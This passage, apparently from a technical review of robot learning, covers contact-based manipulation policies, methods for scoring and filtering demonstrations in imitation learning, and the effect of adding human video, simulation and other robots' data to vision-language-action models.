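They instead build knowledge of physical contact into the robot's program. They use the term environmental constraint for a feature of the surroundings that can guide a movement, such as a flat surface, a hinge or the rails of a drawer. The program represents a task as a sequence of these constraints, without exact distances and angles. To open a drawer with a latched handle, the robot grasps the handle, pushes until it gives way, and then pulls in whatever direction the drawer can move.

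Building such a policy takes four steps:

1. A person guides the arm through the task once, and software divides the recording into phases wherever the force, the speed or the gripper's state changes.
2. The robot replays the recording and pushes gently in other directions. Resistance to these pushes helps it tell whether it is following a straight track, a surface or a hinge.
3. If an expected contact fails to occur in later attempts, the robot stops and a person demonstrates a correction.
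4. During each new attempt, the robot adjusts its estimate of the possible direction of movement according to how the object actually moves.

In one test, the robot had to push a part into a puzzle board and turn it past hidden pins. After one demonstration on one puzzle, it solved that puzzle and two others with different internal shapes in all 30 attempts. Two common imitation-learning methods, ACT and Diffusion Policy, were trained on 30 demonstrations of the first puzzle. ACT got the part into that board in 5 of 10 attempts and Diffusion Policy in 6, but neither completed any of the puzzles.

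This approach also has coverage problems. A policy developed on one door lock opened it in all 20 attempts but failed in all 20 on a second lock, which was taller and looked different. After two human corrections, it opened the second lock in all 20 attempts. The system also relies on textured stickers to recognise some objects, on firmly mounted locks and boards, and on force limits that the researchers set for particular objects. It cannot yet peel vegetables, handle soft materials or write, because these tasks involve continuous contact, changing shapes or a specific path.

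The comparison also doesn't test whether varied data would fail. The imitation-learning policies were trained on demonstrations of only one puzzle, so by Lin and colleagues' reasoning, we shouldn't expect them to solve others. They also lacked the broad robot training that a VLA has. The experiment does show that built-in structure can replace a great deal of data when the designers know the task's structure.

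Scaling results are a partial answer. Lin and colleagues' policies had no built-in knowledge of contact, yet they succeeded in about 90 percent of attempts in unfamiliar places, and π0.5 did household tasks in environments it had never seen. But those tasks tolerated more error than the puzzles. A bottle can be a centimetre off and still pour into the mug, and a firm pull is enough to unplug a charger. The new rooms mainly changed the camera images, while the new puzzles changed shapes that the robot could discover only by touch, so success in new rooms is weak evidence that a policy can handle new shapes of that kind.

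A fairer test would be to train a VLA on 50 demonstrations with each of several dozen locks, then compare it with Li and Brock's system on a lock new to both. If the VLA's success rate rose steadily with the number of training locks, the argument that contact is too sensitive to learn would be much weaker. If the rate stayed flat while Li and Brock's system succeeded with its built-in constraints, collecting demonstrations with more locks would not seem worth the effort.

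Built-in structure can also be combined with models trained on very large datasets. In *Teach and Grow*, Nie, Liu and Wang (2026) use OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to control a robot through software tools for measuring positions, avoiding collisions and moving the arm. The system needs no further training. It works out the steps of a task and the goal of each step from a few demonstrations, then calculates a new grasp and path for the current scene and checks the result of each step before continuing.

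In simulation, the system succeeded in 92.4 percent of attempts on LIBERO-Plus, compared with about 80 percent for OpenVLA-OFT after fine-tuning on 20,000 trajectories made for that benchmark. These results suggest that much of the robustness teams seek from varied robot data can instead come from a general model's broad training and from tools that calculate geometry directly.

The system is slow because the model has to reason and call tools repeatedly. Nie and colleagues therefore propose letting a VLA carry out familiar steps and training it on the system's successful runs. That VLA's reliability would again depend on which situations those runs covered.

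## What makes a demonstration good, and does removing bad ones help?

A demonstration can succeed and still be a bad example to copy. Suppose ten people teleoperate a robot to load mugs into a dishwasher, and every mug ends up in the rack. One operator hesitates for two seconds above each mug to judge the distance, so the recording pairs almost the same image with both waiting and moving. Some operators lift mugs by the handle and others by the rim, for no reason visible in the images. Another operator watches the robot directly and steers it around a bowl that doesn't appear in its camera images.

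Logging errors can also spoil a demonstration. If the software stores each command a fraction of a second late, the command to close the gripper is paired with an image in which the gripper has already closed. A recording may also have the wrong label. Sometimes a demonstration is logged as a success because a mug slipped, bounced off the rack and happened to land upright, even though a policy that copies the movement will break mugs.

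A wrong label is always an error, but the harm from a pause depends on whether the policy uses earlier images, and the harm from a second way of gripping depends on whether the policy can represent more than one movement.

### Consistent actions and varied situations

Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, therefore define the quality of a dataset by what happens after training. The more closely the situations a trained policy reaches match those the demonstrator reached, the better the dataset. By this definition, the same recordings can be good for one learning method and poor for another. They measure the mismatch as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and proved that it is at most

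(1/T) × Σ (T − t) × d_t,

where T is the number of steps in the task and d_t is the average divergence between the policy's and the demonstrator's choice of action at step t, in the situations the policy reaches. In a task of 100 steps, a difference at step 10 has a weight of 90 and the same difference at step 90 has a weight of 10, because early errors have longer to compound.

Consistent actions keep d_t small because they are easier to learn. Varied situations help because the data then covers the situations a policy reaches when it drifts slightly off course. The two aims conflict when the variety comes from the operator. An operator who takes a different route to the mug each time records more arm positions, but also different actions for similar images.

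Belkhale and colleagues separated the two effects in two simulated tasks, moving a point to a target without hitting an obstacle and fitting a square nut onto a peg with a robot arm. A hand-written program supplied the demonstrations. In some datasets, random pushes disturbed the movement while the recorded action stayed correct. In others, the program's own actions were noisy, and the dataset recorded them with the noise included. The researchers matched the two kinds of noise so that both produced the same spread of situations.

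Pushes improved the policy, although in the nut task they began to hurt it once they spread the recordings across too many situations. Noisy actions were only moderately worse than pushes with 1,000 recordings of the point task or 200 of the nut task, because the errors averaged out. They were much worse with 10 and 50 recordings, respectively. Pushes and noisy actions produced the same variety of situations, so the inconsistent actions must have caused the difference.

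This matches the advice of Lin, Hu and colleagues to vary the setting but not the way of performing the task. It also helps explain why the pushes studied by Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues work.

Measuring these properties in human recordings was harder. The table shows nut task results for recordings from people with different levels of skill. Action variance is how much the recorded actions differ between similar situations.

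| Operators | Recordings | Success of trained policy (%) | Average length (steps) | Action variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proficient | 200 | 58 | 150 | 0.073 |
| Better | 100 | 36 | 190 | 0.062 |
| Okay | 100 | 12 | 250 | 0.099 |
| Worse | 100 | 2 | 350 | 0.061 |

The length of the recordings ranks the four groups correctly, as it did in a second task, moving a can. Action variance does not, since the worst group has the lowest value. Belkhale and colleagues watched these recordings and saw people grasping the nut in different places instead of by its handle. They suspect that a measure taken one step at a time misses this inconsistency, because the consequences of a different grasp appear only later.

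### Cheap filters based on smoothness

Length and jerkiness are attractive filters because a team can calculate them from a recording without training a policy or running a robot. *Learning from the Best* (2026) describes RINSE, a filter that combines a smoothness measure from rehabilitation science with a score for how far the robot's path strays from a smoothed reference path, with an allowance for contact. Policies trained on the recordings RINSE selected often matched or beat policies trained on the full dataset, despite using substantially fewer demonstrations.

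*Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success* (2026) audits published smoothness measures while controlling for recording length. The measures can separate skilled operators from unskilled ones, but they do not predict success. Skilled operators also tend to make shorter recordings, so some of a smoothness filter's apparent benefit may come from selecting for length. Sorting recordings by duration is therefore a sensible baseline for more elaborate methods.

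### Varied but predictable actions

A dataset in which the robot always makes the same smooth movement would pass a smoothness filter, but it would not teach a policy to respond to what it sees. Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, instead score demonstrations by how much the situation reveals about the action. Their measure is

I(S;A) = H(A) − H(A|S),

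where S is the situation and A is the action. H(A) is the entropy of the actions across the whole dataset, and H(A|S) is what remains of it once the situation is known.

Suppose a mug is equally often on the left and on the right. If the operator always reaches towards it, the actions have an entropy of one bit, and the mug's position fully determines each action, so the mutual information I(S;A) is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the operator always reaches left, it is 0 − 0 = 0 because the actions never vary. If the operator reaches left or right at random, it is 1 − 1 = 0 because the mug's position doesn't help predict the action. The measure is therefore highest when actions vary across the dataset but are predictable in each situation.

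Calculating this from camera images would normally take far more data than most robot teams have, so Hejna and colleagues first train networks to compress the images and action chunks into short lists of numbers. A step then scores well if steps with similar images have similar actions and those actions are less common elsewhere. A demonstration's score is the average of its steps' scores. Removing individual low-scoring steps would be a mistake, because the moment when the gripper closes is hard to predict and scores lowest even in good demonstrations.

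The tests included both natural and planted defects. To test natural defects, Hejna and colleagues used simulated tasks from RoboMimic, a benchmark with 300 human demonstrations per task from operators of differing skill. Their filtering method raised success on the can task by more than 10 percent compared with training on the full dataset. On the nut task, it was the only method tested that beat training on the full dataset. They also used recordings of novices picking sweets out of a bin with a two-armed robot, and sometimes just playing with it. A policy trained with half of these recordings removed scored higher than one trained on all of them.

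For the planted defects, operators deliberately dropped objects, moved jerkily or took long detours in half of the recordings on another real robot. They recorded 80 demonstrations of putting a dish in a rack and 60 of putting a pen in a cup. Training on the best-scoring half beat training on a random half for both tasks. On the pen task, however, training on all the recordings worked slightly better than filtering. Hejna and colleagues attribute this to the pen task being harder, so that the network needs more data to learn to interpret its images.

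Their method can overrate demonstrations from hesitant operators, because a robot that stands still is highly predictable and a long pause can therefore raise the score. They recommend removing pauses beforehand and checking that every demonstration completes the task, though that check would not catch a demonstration that succeeded by luck.

### Tracing success back to a demonstration

None of these measures uses the results of running the policy. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimate how much each demonstration raises or lowers the policy's chance of success. The score of a demonstration is

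−∇J · H⁻¹ · ∇L.

J is the policy's expected return, which counts each success as +1 and each failure as −1. Its gradient ∇J lists how much J would change if each of the policy's parameters increased slightly. L is the training loss on the demonstration being scored, which measures how badly the policy predicts the demonstrated actions, and ∇L is its gradient. H is the Hessian of the training loss on the whole dataset, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. It is unrelated to the entropy in the previous formula.

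If training gave the demonstration slightly more weight, the parameters would shift in proportion to −H⁻¹ · ∇L. This shift makes the policy fit the demonstration better, but it moves the parameters less in directions that the rest of the data tightly constrains. Multiplying the shift by ∇J gives a score for the demonstration's effect on success, which is positive if the demonstration helps.

For a policy with a single parameter, suppose ∇J is 0.5, H is 2 and ∇L is −1. The score is −0.5 × ½ × (−1) = 0.25. In a dataset of 100 demonstrations, each has a weight of 1/100, so removing this one would lower J by about 0.0025. Because J is twice the success rate minus 1, the success rate would fall by about 0.125 percentage points. This effect is too small to detect by retraining the policy and counting successes, but the scores can still rank the demonstrations.

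The recordings are enough to calculate ∇L and H. ∇J is harder to obtain because success depends on friction, contact and everything else that happens between the robot's command and the result, and the software has no equations for these. Agia and colleagues estimate it from rollouts:

1. They run the trained policy and record its actions and whether it succeeded.
2. For each action, they calculate which changes to the parameters would have made it more likely.
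3. They add up these changes over the rollout and reverse their sign if the rollout failed.
4. They average the results over all rollouts.

The policy gradient, a standard tool of reinforcement learning, is ∇J, the average over rollouts of R × Σ ∇log π(a|s). R is +1 for a successful rollout and −1 for a failed one, and the sum runs over the actions in the rollout. Following this gradient makes the policy more likely to repeat its actions from successful rollouts and less likely to repeat those from failed ones. Diffusion policies do not give π(a|s) directly, so Agia and colleagues substitute a related quantity that is easier to calculate.

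Estimates of each demonstration's effect are noisy when they come from few rollouts, but ranking demonstrations takes less precision than measuring their individual effects. In simulation, the ranking stabilized after 25 to 50 rollouts on the two easier tasks and 50 to 100 on the hardest. The tests on a real arm used 25 rollouts.

### When a smooth demonstration does harm

One of those real-robot tests was the bookshelf experiment, in which a policy often pulled a book out horizontally even though another book lay on top of it. The 120 demonstrations contained 60 horizontal pulls, all against a white background. Of the 60 vertical pulls, 20 had a white background and 40 a dark one. Each horizontal pull was a good way to remove the book, since nothing lay on top of it. But 60 of the 80 demonstrations with a white background showed a horizontal pull, so a policy could predict the movement fairly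 well from the background colour alone.

Suppose a team applies a filter that prefers simple, smooth movements. It keeps all 60 horizontal pulls and half of the vertical ones, 10 with a white background and 20 with a dark one. Of the 70 remaining recordings with a white background, 60, or 86 percent, show a horizontal pull. The filter has removed untidy recordings but strengthened the coincidental link between white backgrounds and horizontal pulls. If the team instead removes 40 of the horizontal pulls, the white recordings are evenly divided between the two movements. A white background then no longer indicates which movement to use, so the policy has to look for the book on top.

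The real filters behaved in much the same way. The mutual-information method ranked the horizontal pulls higher, which varied less, and barely improved the policy. A third method, which trained a classifier to tell failed rollouts from successful ones, seemed to attribute the failures to the book on top, since that book was present whenever the policy failed. CUPID traced the failures to the horizontal pulls with a white background. After it removed half of the demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 21 of 25 attempts instead of 11. The researchers had created the coincidence deliberately, but every recording showed the task being done correctly.

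In another test, a robot had to tuck a box under a shelf. Demonstrators slid the box into place in one smooth movement in 80 recordings, and in another 40 they first picked it up and put it down in front of the shelf. Before testing, the researchers shifted the weight inside the box, which made sliding unreliable. The policy trained on the original mixture slid the box in every attempt and always failed. CUPID could still learn from these rollouts, because it counts each failure against the demonstrations that led to it. Policies trained on its selections succeeded in 84 to 88 percent of attempts. Here, too, the mutual-information method rated the less uniform pick-and-place recordings lower in quality, and the resulting policy kept sliding the box.

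CUPID had less of an advantage over measures of quality when the defects were clumsy movements. Agia and colleagues recorded 160 demonstrations of tying a rope in a figure of eight, in four grades from steady and clean to uneven with retries. Choosing data with CUPID improved success by 38 percent on average, and combining CUPID with a penalty for noisy or unusual demonstrations improved success further. The same combination failed on the box and bookshelf tasks, so a team needs some idea of what is wrong with its data before choosing a filter.

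### Comparing with demonstrations held back from training

Running a robot 25 times for every scoring exercise takes time, and someone has to reset the scene. *Quality over Quantity* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) replaces these runs with a small set of good demonstrations held back from training. A training step scores well if learning from it would change the parameters in the same direction as learning from one of the held-back steps. The score uses only the closest match among the held-back steps, because a step that shows how to reach for a mug has little to do with most other steps. Averaging over all the held-back steps gave worse results.

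Like Hejna and colleagues, they keep or remove whole recordings. Selecting individual steps gave them too many grasping moments and too few approaches to the object.

A simulated dataset contained 100 recordings of a robot placing a can in the correct bin and 100 of failed attempts. With 10 good recordings as a reference, the method kept half of the dataset, and 99.4 percent of the steps it kept came from successes. A policy trained on this half succeeded in 99.2 percent of attempts, compared with 76.0 percent for a policy trained on the best rival filter's selection. For a real robot, Lee and colleagues started with 60 successful and 40 failed recordings of a banana-grasping task. They kept 60 of these and fine-tuned a GR00T model on them. The model succeeded in 86.7 percent of attempts, compared with 56.7 percent for the best rival.

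In principle, these defects were easy to find, because a team that knows which attempts failed can delete them. Lee and colleagues used that knowledge to decide how many recordings to keep. Their test with several objects is more informative, because all 80 recordings showed successful movements of a peach, a mango, a snack or some gum. They selected the 40 most relevant to moving a banana, and a policy trained on those succeeded in 93.3 percent of attempts, a much higher rate than the policy trained on all 80 achieved.

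The method can also use a policy's own rollouts when no good demonstrations are available. A policy trained on 100 successful and 50 failed recordings of opening a cabinet succeeded in 5 of 20 attempts. Lee and colleagues used the five successes as good examples and the 15 failures as bad ones to choose which 100 of the 150 recordings to keep, and training on those produced a better policy.

### Choosing from a large earlier dataset

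Finding useful recordings in a collection made for other purposes is a different problem from removing bad ones. A team working on a dishwasher task might have 30 demonstrations and want to add the most helpful parts of Open X-Embodiment. *DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2025) estimates how training on each part of the large dataset would affect a policy's prediction error on a team's own demonstrations.

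In the simplest version of the method, the researchers trained 10,000 small policies, each on a random tenth of the data, and measured each policy's error. They then used regression to give every recording a score, so that the scores in any subset add up to the predicted performance of a policy trained on that subset. Repeating this with larger models would take far too much computation, so for those they calculated the scores from gradients taken through part of the training process.

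In Meta-World, a benchmark of 50 simulated tasks, DataMIL selected from a mix of expert recordings and poor ones from a learning agent that succeeded only 21 percent of the time. It kept 10 percent of the data and beat the best competing method by about 10 percent on average. On ten long LIBERO tasks, training on the 10 percent it selected raised average success to 37.8 percent, from 27.7 percent with all the data. LIBERO's recordings are clean, so the gain came from finding the relevant ones. Choosing recordings with similar images and actions did almost as well, at 36.4 percent, and DataMIL had the best result on only two of the ten tasks.

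In the real-robot tests, the added training data came from Open X-Embodiment, a collection that contained none of the test tasks. The table compares policies trained on the team's own demonstrations alone, on those plus a random sample of the collection, and on those plus an equally large sample selected by DataMIL.

| Task | Share of collection kept (%) | Own data only (%) | Random sample added (%) | DataMIL selection added (%) | Attempts |
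|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 1 | 21.4 | 35.7 | 50.0 | 14 |
| Pouch | 0.75 | 17.6 | 17.6 | 70.6 | 17 |
| Sink | 0.5 | 33.3 | 43.6 | 64.1 | 39 |
| Bread, napkin and drawer | 1 | 9.4 | 26.6 | 59.4 | 32 |

The last row counts partly completed tasks as half a success. The gain on the pouch task, from 3 to 12 successes in 17 attempts, is too large to be explained by chance variation between attempts. The gain on the ball task is only two successes in 14, and one rival method did better on that task. Each result comes from a single training run.

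The collection has no recordings of the robot used in the sink task, yet recordings of other robots working at a tabletop helped it. The most helpful and most harmful recordings often looked alike and came from the same source. This fits Belkhale and colleagues' account, because a recording that pairs a familiar image with a conflicting action makes the right action harder to learn. The resemblance also explains why a search for similar images can select harmful recordings.

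Both DataMIL and Lee and colleagues' method rely on predicting held-back actions, which is a poor guide to whether a policy succeeds. But in Dass and colleagues' tests on four simulated tasks, policies trained on data selected by prediction error did only slightly worse than those trained on data selected by actual success. A measure can be too noisy to forecast a success rate and still be good enough to separate useful recordings from harmful ones. In the bookshelf task, however, if the held-back demonstrations had the same mixture of backgrounds, relying on the same coincidence would still improve a policy's predictions.

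### What filtering can cost

Removing data always risks losing coverage. A filter that keeps the most typical 80 percent of a household dataset, for example, might remove every recording of a mug lying on its side. Even a poor demonstration may contain the only recording of a situation. The policy that put a pen in a cup seems to have gained more from extra recordings than it lost from their mistakes. The retries in the lower-graded rope demonstrations may also have value, since failed attempts can be useful in other kinds of training.

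The benefit also varies with the task. When Agia and colleagues trained diffusion policies on three simulated tasks from RoboMimic, about 15 percent of the data was enough for lifting a cube. On a difficult two-arm task, a policy trained on less than a third of the original 300 demonstrations beat the published result for the full dataset. On the nut task, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse.

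Hejna and colleagues found the opposite on the nut task, where policies trained on their filtered data did better than policies trained on the full dataset. The two experiments used different subsets of the data and different inputs, but the type of policy is a likely reason for the disagreement. Hejna and colleagues trained a simpler network, while the other experiment used a diffusion policy, which can represent several ways of doing a task and so may learn something from untidy demonstrations. Human quality ratings cannot replace testing the policy either. The mutual-information filter kept the demonstrations that people had rated highest, yet policies trained on CUPID's selections did as well or better.

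A score also applies only to the conditions under which it was measured. CUPID ranked lifting the box above sliding it because the altered weight made sliding fail. With the original box, the same calculation might have ranked sliding higher. A team that scores its data using 25 rollouts in one kitchen may remove recordings that the policy needs in another, so the rollouts or held-back demonstrations need to cover the intended range of use. None of the methods determines how much data to remove, so the team has to train and test several policies on selections of different sizes.

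Deliberately corrupted demonstrations are harder to catch than clumsy ones. A fumbling operator tends to leave long, jerky or unpredictable recordings, which many filters are designed to detect. An attacker can record smooth, consistent movements that are wrong in only one situation, and a filter based on smoothness or predictability would be unlikely to remove them. Scoring by rollouts or held-back demonstrations could expose them, but only if those include the situation in question and nobody has tampered with them. The mistakes planted in the tests by Hejna, Lee and their colleagues were ordinary errors, so good results there are weak evidence of protection against an attack. Recording who made each demonstration and taking the held-back set from trusted operators offer some protection that does not depend on the scores.

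### From hundreds of recordings to pretraining

Most of this evidence comes from small datasets. The largest dataset Hejna and colleagues filtered had 1,000 recordings, and those of Agia and Lee had a few hundred. Dass and colleagues searched about 300,000 recordings, but only to select data for one to three tasks at a time, and they trained a small version of Octo, an early open robot policy. The calculation took three to four days on four large graphics processors, and each new set of tasks would require repeating it. CUPID's scoring takes about as much compute as training the policy, which is little for a small model but a lot for a VLA trained on 10,000 hours of data.

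Filtering helps when a team fine-tunes a VLA. Agia and colleagues used small diffusion policies to choose data for the rope and box tasks, then fine-tuned π0 on the selections. The resulting models did much better than π0 fine-tuned on all the demonstrations, which could not complete either task reliably, so pretraining had not taught the model to ignore poor demonstrations. The result also suggests that a small policy can select data for a large one, which would take less compute than using the large one to select it. The benefit did not transfer fully, though. π0 did better than the diffusion policies when trained on the unfiltered data, but no better, and sometimes slightly worse, than they did when trained on the filtered data.

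For pretraining, developers have mostly made coarser decisions. According to Hejna and colleagues, the developers of OpenVLA sharply reduced the weight of DROID in their training mixture because it made the model worse. DROID covers more scenes than most robot datasets, so broad coverage did not make up for whatever was wrong with it. The problem may be that its operators had too little supervision and recorded too wide a range of behaviour. As an alternative to removing data, Ai and colleagues attach quality scores to the training episodes for π0.7. The model can then still learn from an untidy recording of a rare situation, even though it is labelled as a poor performance.

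## Can human video, simulation and other robots' data fill the gaps?

Sending a robot and an operator to a thousand kitchens is impractical, so a team can supplement its own robot's demonstrations with human video, simulation and other robots' data, which already exist or cost less to produce. Each source fills only some of the gaps.

| Source | What it can add | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Images with text | Names and appearance of objects, spatial relations | Any movement |
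| Human video | Homes, objects, the order of steps, paths of the hand | Robot commands, contact forces |
| Simulation | Exact actions for the right robot in any number of layouts | Realistic images, dependable physics of contact |
| Other robots | Real movements with real objects in new places | The target robot's own arm, gripper and cameras |

### Five kinds of added data

Results from different teams are hard to compare because their robots, models and tests differ. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, which Lin, Arora and colleagues presented at the 2026 Robotics: Science and Systems conference, made its comparisons with one model design and one two-armed robot. The team started with 523 hours of demonstrations on that robot, 45 of them simulated. They could add 1,150 hours from 12 other robot setups, 2,271 hours of first-person human video, and 50 million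 image-text samples. They trained 89 VLAs and tested them in 58,000 simulated and 2,835 real rollouts.

Two of the five kinds of added data came from the target robot's own recordings. One was written descriptions of the robot's movements, produced by a script or a language model. The other was the robot's actions converted into discrete tokens, using either a near-lossless method called FAST or a coarser code. The team paired human video with either written descriptions or "latent actions", which are codes that a separate model learns from the changes between video frames.

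The simulated tests had 13 familiar tasks and 8 new ones, with 50 rollouts per task in each condition. The new tasks required new skills or new combinations of skills, but used familiar objects and surroundings. The shifted conditions changed the lighting, textures, cameras and irrelevant objects. On the real robot, the team tested whether policies followed pick-and-place instructions, using only the kinds of data that had helped in simulation.

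| Added data | Familiar tasks | Shifted conditions | New tasks | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images with text | No clear change | Better | Better | Better |
| Descriptions of robot movements | No clear change | Better | Better | Better |
| Other robots' demonstrations | No clear change | Better | Better | Better |
| Human video with descriptions | No clear change | Better | Better | Better |
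| Human video with latent actions | No clear change | No clear gain | Better in some setups | No test |
| Robot actions as FAST tokens | No clear change | No gain | Worse | No test |
| Robot actions as coarser tokens | No clear change | Slightly worse | Slightly better | No test |

The first column matters for reliability. If a robot drops one mug in ten in the kitchen where it trained, these results give no reason to expect that adding human video, simulation or other robots' data will fix the problem.

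The three most helpful sources were images with text, descriptions of human video, and the language model's descriptions of robot movements. All three train the model to connect images with words. A longer version of *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (2026) tested the vision-language part of each policy separately. After training on robot data alone, that part could no longer produce language, much as *TwinBrainVLA* found. Adding image-text data prevented this loss. Policies with better language and vision scores also coped better with new tasks, but this correlation doesn't prove causation.

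The timing of the added data mattered too. Image-text data and descriptions of human video helped in the first phase of training, and also when the team kept them in the second phase alongside the target robot's actions. Other robots' demonstrations worked best when used only in the first phase. Lin, Arora and colleagues suggest that varied movements help the policy at first, but that it then has to specialise in its own arm.

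Latent actions improved performance on new tasks when they were used in an extra first phase of training. The gain disappeared in a comparison where both policies had plenty of robot data and computation, so it may have come from the extra training. Latent actions were more useful when the target robot had little data of its own.

### Do the gains add up?

The gains accumulated when the team added the four helpful sources one after another. The final policy succeeded in 72.6 percent of attempts at new simulated tasks and averaged 69.4 percent completion on the real instruction-following tasks, counting partial progress. The reported improvements over robot data alone are 36.4 and 45.3 percent. The original scores were about 36 and 24 percent if these are percentage points, or about 53 and 48 percent if they are relative gains.

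This experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from each source, because the team added them in only one order. The final policy also went through more phases of training, with larger batches, so some of its advantage may come from extra computation, as the team suspected with latent actions.

### What a robot can learn from human video

*What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (Li, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested human video as a source of movements. The researchers used 532 cooking videos in which people moved naturally, without imitating a robot. Several cameras filmed each scene, so the researchers could calculate the right hand's position accurately. This gave them 28 hours of usable movement.

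The researchers also recorded 3,000 robot demonstrations of six tasks, including stacking and pouring, with 50 demonstrations in each of 10 training environments per task. The tests took place in four new environments, each with an unfamiliar object and background. The whole study used 3,480 real rollouts.

| Training environments per task | Success with robot data only (%) | Success with human video added (%) |
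|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.0 | 41.7 |
| 5 | 32.5 | 53.6 |
| 10 | 53.6 | 66.1 |

Training in five environments with the videos gave the same success rate as training in ten without them. The same 28 hours of cooking video helped each task about as much as 250 more robot demonstrations. This comparison is rough because the margins of error are around 10 points either way.

The benefit depended on the quality of the hand position data. When the researchers estimated hand positions from a single camera, as most web video would require, success with three environments was only 24.7 percent. The benefit also depended on camera zoom. In a test on one task, a strong zoom mismatch between the human and robot images removed the benefit, leaving success at 25.0 percent compared with 26.2 percent for robot data alone.

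Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, fine-tuned π0.5 on robot data and 14 hours of human video. Each of their four tests involved a new home, new objects or a new rule that appeared only in the video. Adding the video raised success at tidying a spice rack in a new home from 32 to 71 percent, and at tidying a dresser from 25 to 50 percent. In another test, the robot data showed eggs going into cartons, but only the video showed people sorting them by colour. Sorting accuracy rose from 57 percent, close to random placement, to 78 percent.

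These gains appeared only after varied pretraining on robots. The video did not help policies that had no robot pretraining, or those pretrained with a quarter of the full variety of scenes and tasks. Li and colleagues' policies benefited without robot pretraining, probably because their network had separate input and output layers for human and robot movements. Kareer and colleagues, by contrast, treated the person as another robot. When Li and colleagues used the same layers for both, success fell from about 42 to 17.5 percent.

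More human video improves some parts of a robot's movement more reliably than others. In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) held the amount of robot training fixed and increased the human video a hundredfold, to about 1,850 hours. Their VLA's error in predicting the path of the robot's wrist fell by 20 percent on real recordings and 15 percent on simulated ones, but its predictions of wrist rotation and finger position did not consistently improve. Yuan and colleagues suggest that tracking errors hide small movements, and that human and robot hands need different adjustments to keep hold of an object.

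After fine-tuning, the VLA's success rate on simulated household tasks rose from 38.3 to 43.8 percent. With 240 attempts, that is about 13 more successes, which could be due to chance. A world-action model improved by a similar amount, from 39.6 to 45.4 percent, so a small real effect is plausible.

### Mixing simulated and real demonstrations

*Zero-HLM* (2026) trained policies for a humanoid robot on 100 real demonstrations per task plus either 400 or 800 simulated ones. In 20 real trials on each of three tasks, the policies trained with 800 simulated demonstrations succeeded 11, 12 and 9 times, compared with 9, 11 and 8 times for those trained with 400. The difference in total successes, 32 versus 28 out of 60, is too small to rule out chance. On the first task, both mixtures did worse than a policy trained on 800 simulated demonstrations alone.

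The paper suggests that differences between simulated and real images limited the benefit of combining them. The simulated demonstrations also covered the same range of positions and paths as the real ones, so doubling them added repetition but little coverage. This may also explain the small gain.

*RoboMIND 2.0* (2025) found a clearer benefit on physical robots. It compared real data alone, simulated data alone, equal amounts of both, and five times as much simulated as real data. All the policies benefited from mixing. On two difficult tasks that involve a lot of contact, going from equal amounts to five times as much simulated data raised the success rate of a model called XR-1 from 0.8 to 0.9 and from 0.5 to 0.7. ACT never succeeded on either task with any mixture.

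### Twenty thousand hours from nine kinds of robot

In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) pretrained LingBot-VLA on about 20,000 hours of teleoperation from nine kinds of two-armed robot. On 25 real-world tasks, the success rate kept rising as they increased the pretraining data from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, with no sign of levelling off. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of more hours from the effect of more varied data.

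The final success rates were still low. The team fine-tuned the model on 130 demonstrations of each of 100 tasks on four kinds of robot, then ran 15 trials for each task and robot. LingBot-VLA succeeded in 16.9 percent of attempts, compared with 13.0 percent for π0.5 and 7.3 percent for GR00T N1.6. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot finished every step within three minutes. On average, LingBot-VLA completed 35 percent of a task.

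These averages combine tasks with very different success rates. On one of the robots, the model succeeded in every attempt at one task and in none at many others. All four kinds of robot had appeared in the pretraining data, so the test doesn't show how well the model would adapt to an unfamiliar one. In simulation, the model succeeded in 88.6 percent of attempts on a different set of 50 tasks.

The developers later pretrained LingBot-VLA 2.0 on even more data, with about 50,000 hours from 20 robot configurations and 10,000 hours of human video (*From Foundation to Application*, 2026).

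### When added data makes a policy worse

Added data can reduce performance, an effect called negative transfer. Suppose the target robot must lower its hand 10 centimetres to grasp a mug, while a robot with a longer gripper needs to lower its hand only 6. If the policy can't tell the robots apart, and training minimises the squared error on equal amounts of data from each, it will learn to move 8 centimetres, which is wrong for both. With nine target-robot examples for every one from the other robot, it will learn 9.6 centimetres. Flow matching avoids this averaging, but the policy might then produce the other robot's movement.

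A network with completely separate parts for the two robots would avoid this conflict, but neither part would learn from the other robot's data. As a compromise, Li and colleagues share most of the network, so that it can learn about objects from both kinds of data, but use separate layers to translate that knowledge into human or robot movements.

In Kareer and colleagues' dresser task, human video did not help models pretrained on half or less of the full variety of robot data, and it may have made some of them worse. Unlike human video, the FAST tokens in Lin, Arora and colleagues' study came from the target robot. The team suspects that predicting these tokens, which encode the robot's movements almost exactly, trained the model to reproduce details at the expense of more general features.

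### How developers weight the sources

Developers can limit negative transfer by controlling how often training uses each source. For simulated and real data, *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025) writes the total training loss as

L = α × L_sim + (1 − α) × L_real,

where L_sim and L_real are the average losses on the two datasets. In practice, α is the probability of drawing a training example from the simulated data. If α is 0.9, nine out of ten examples are simulated, whatever the sizes of the datasets.

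*A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (2026) gives a rule for narrowing the search for a good ratio. If the smaller dataset has N demonstrations and the larger has M, and M is more than five times N, the smaller dataset's share should lie between

N / (N + M) and √(N / M).

The lower limit for the real share is the share that real data would have if the team pooled all the data. With 50 real and 500 simulated demonstrations, the real share should be between about 9 and 32 percent. With 10 real and 3,000 simulated, it should be between 0.3 and 6 percent. The best results in the paper's experiments fell within the suggested ranges, but a team still has to test several ratios. *HyperSim* (2026), which also has far more simulated than real data, similarly sets α slightly below 1.

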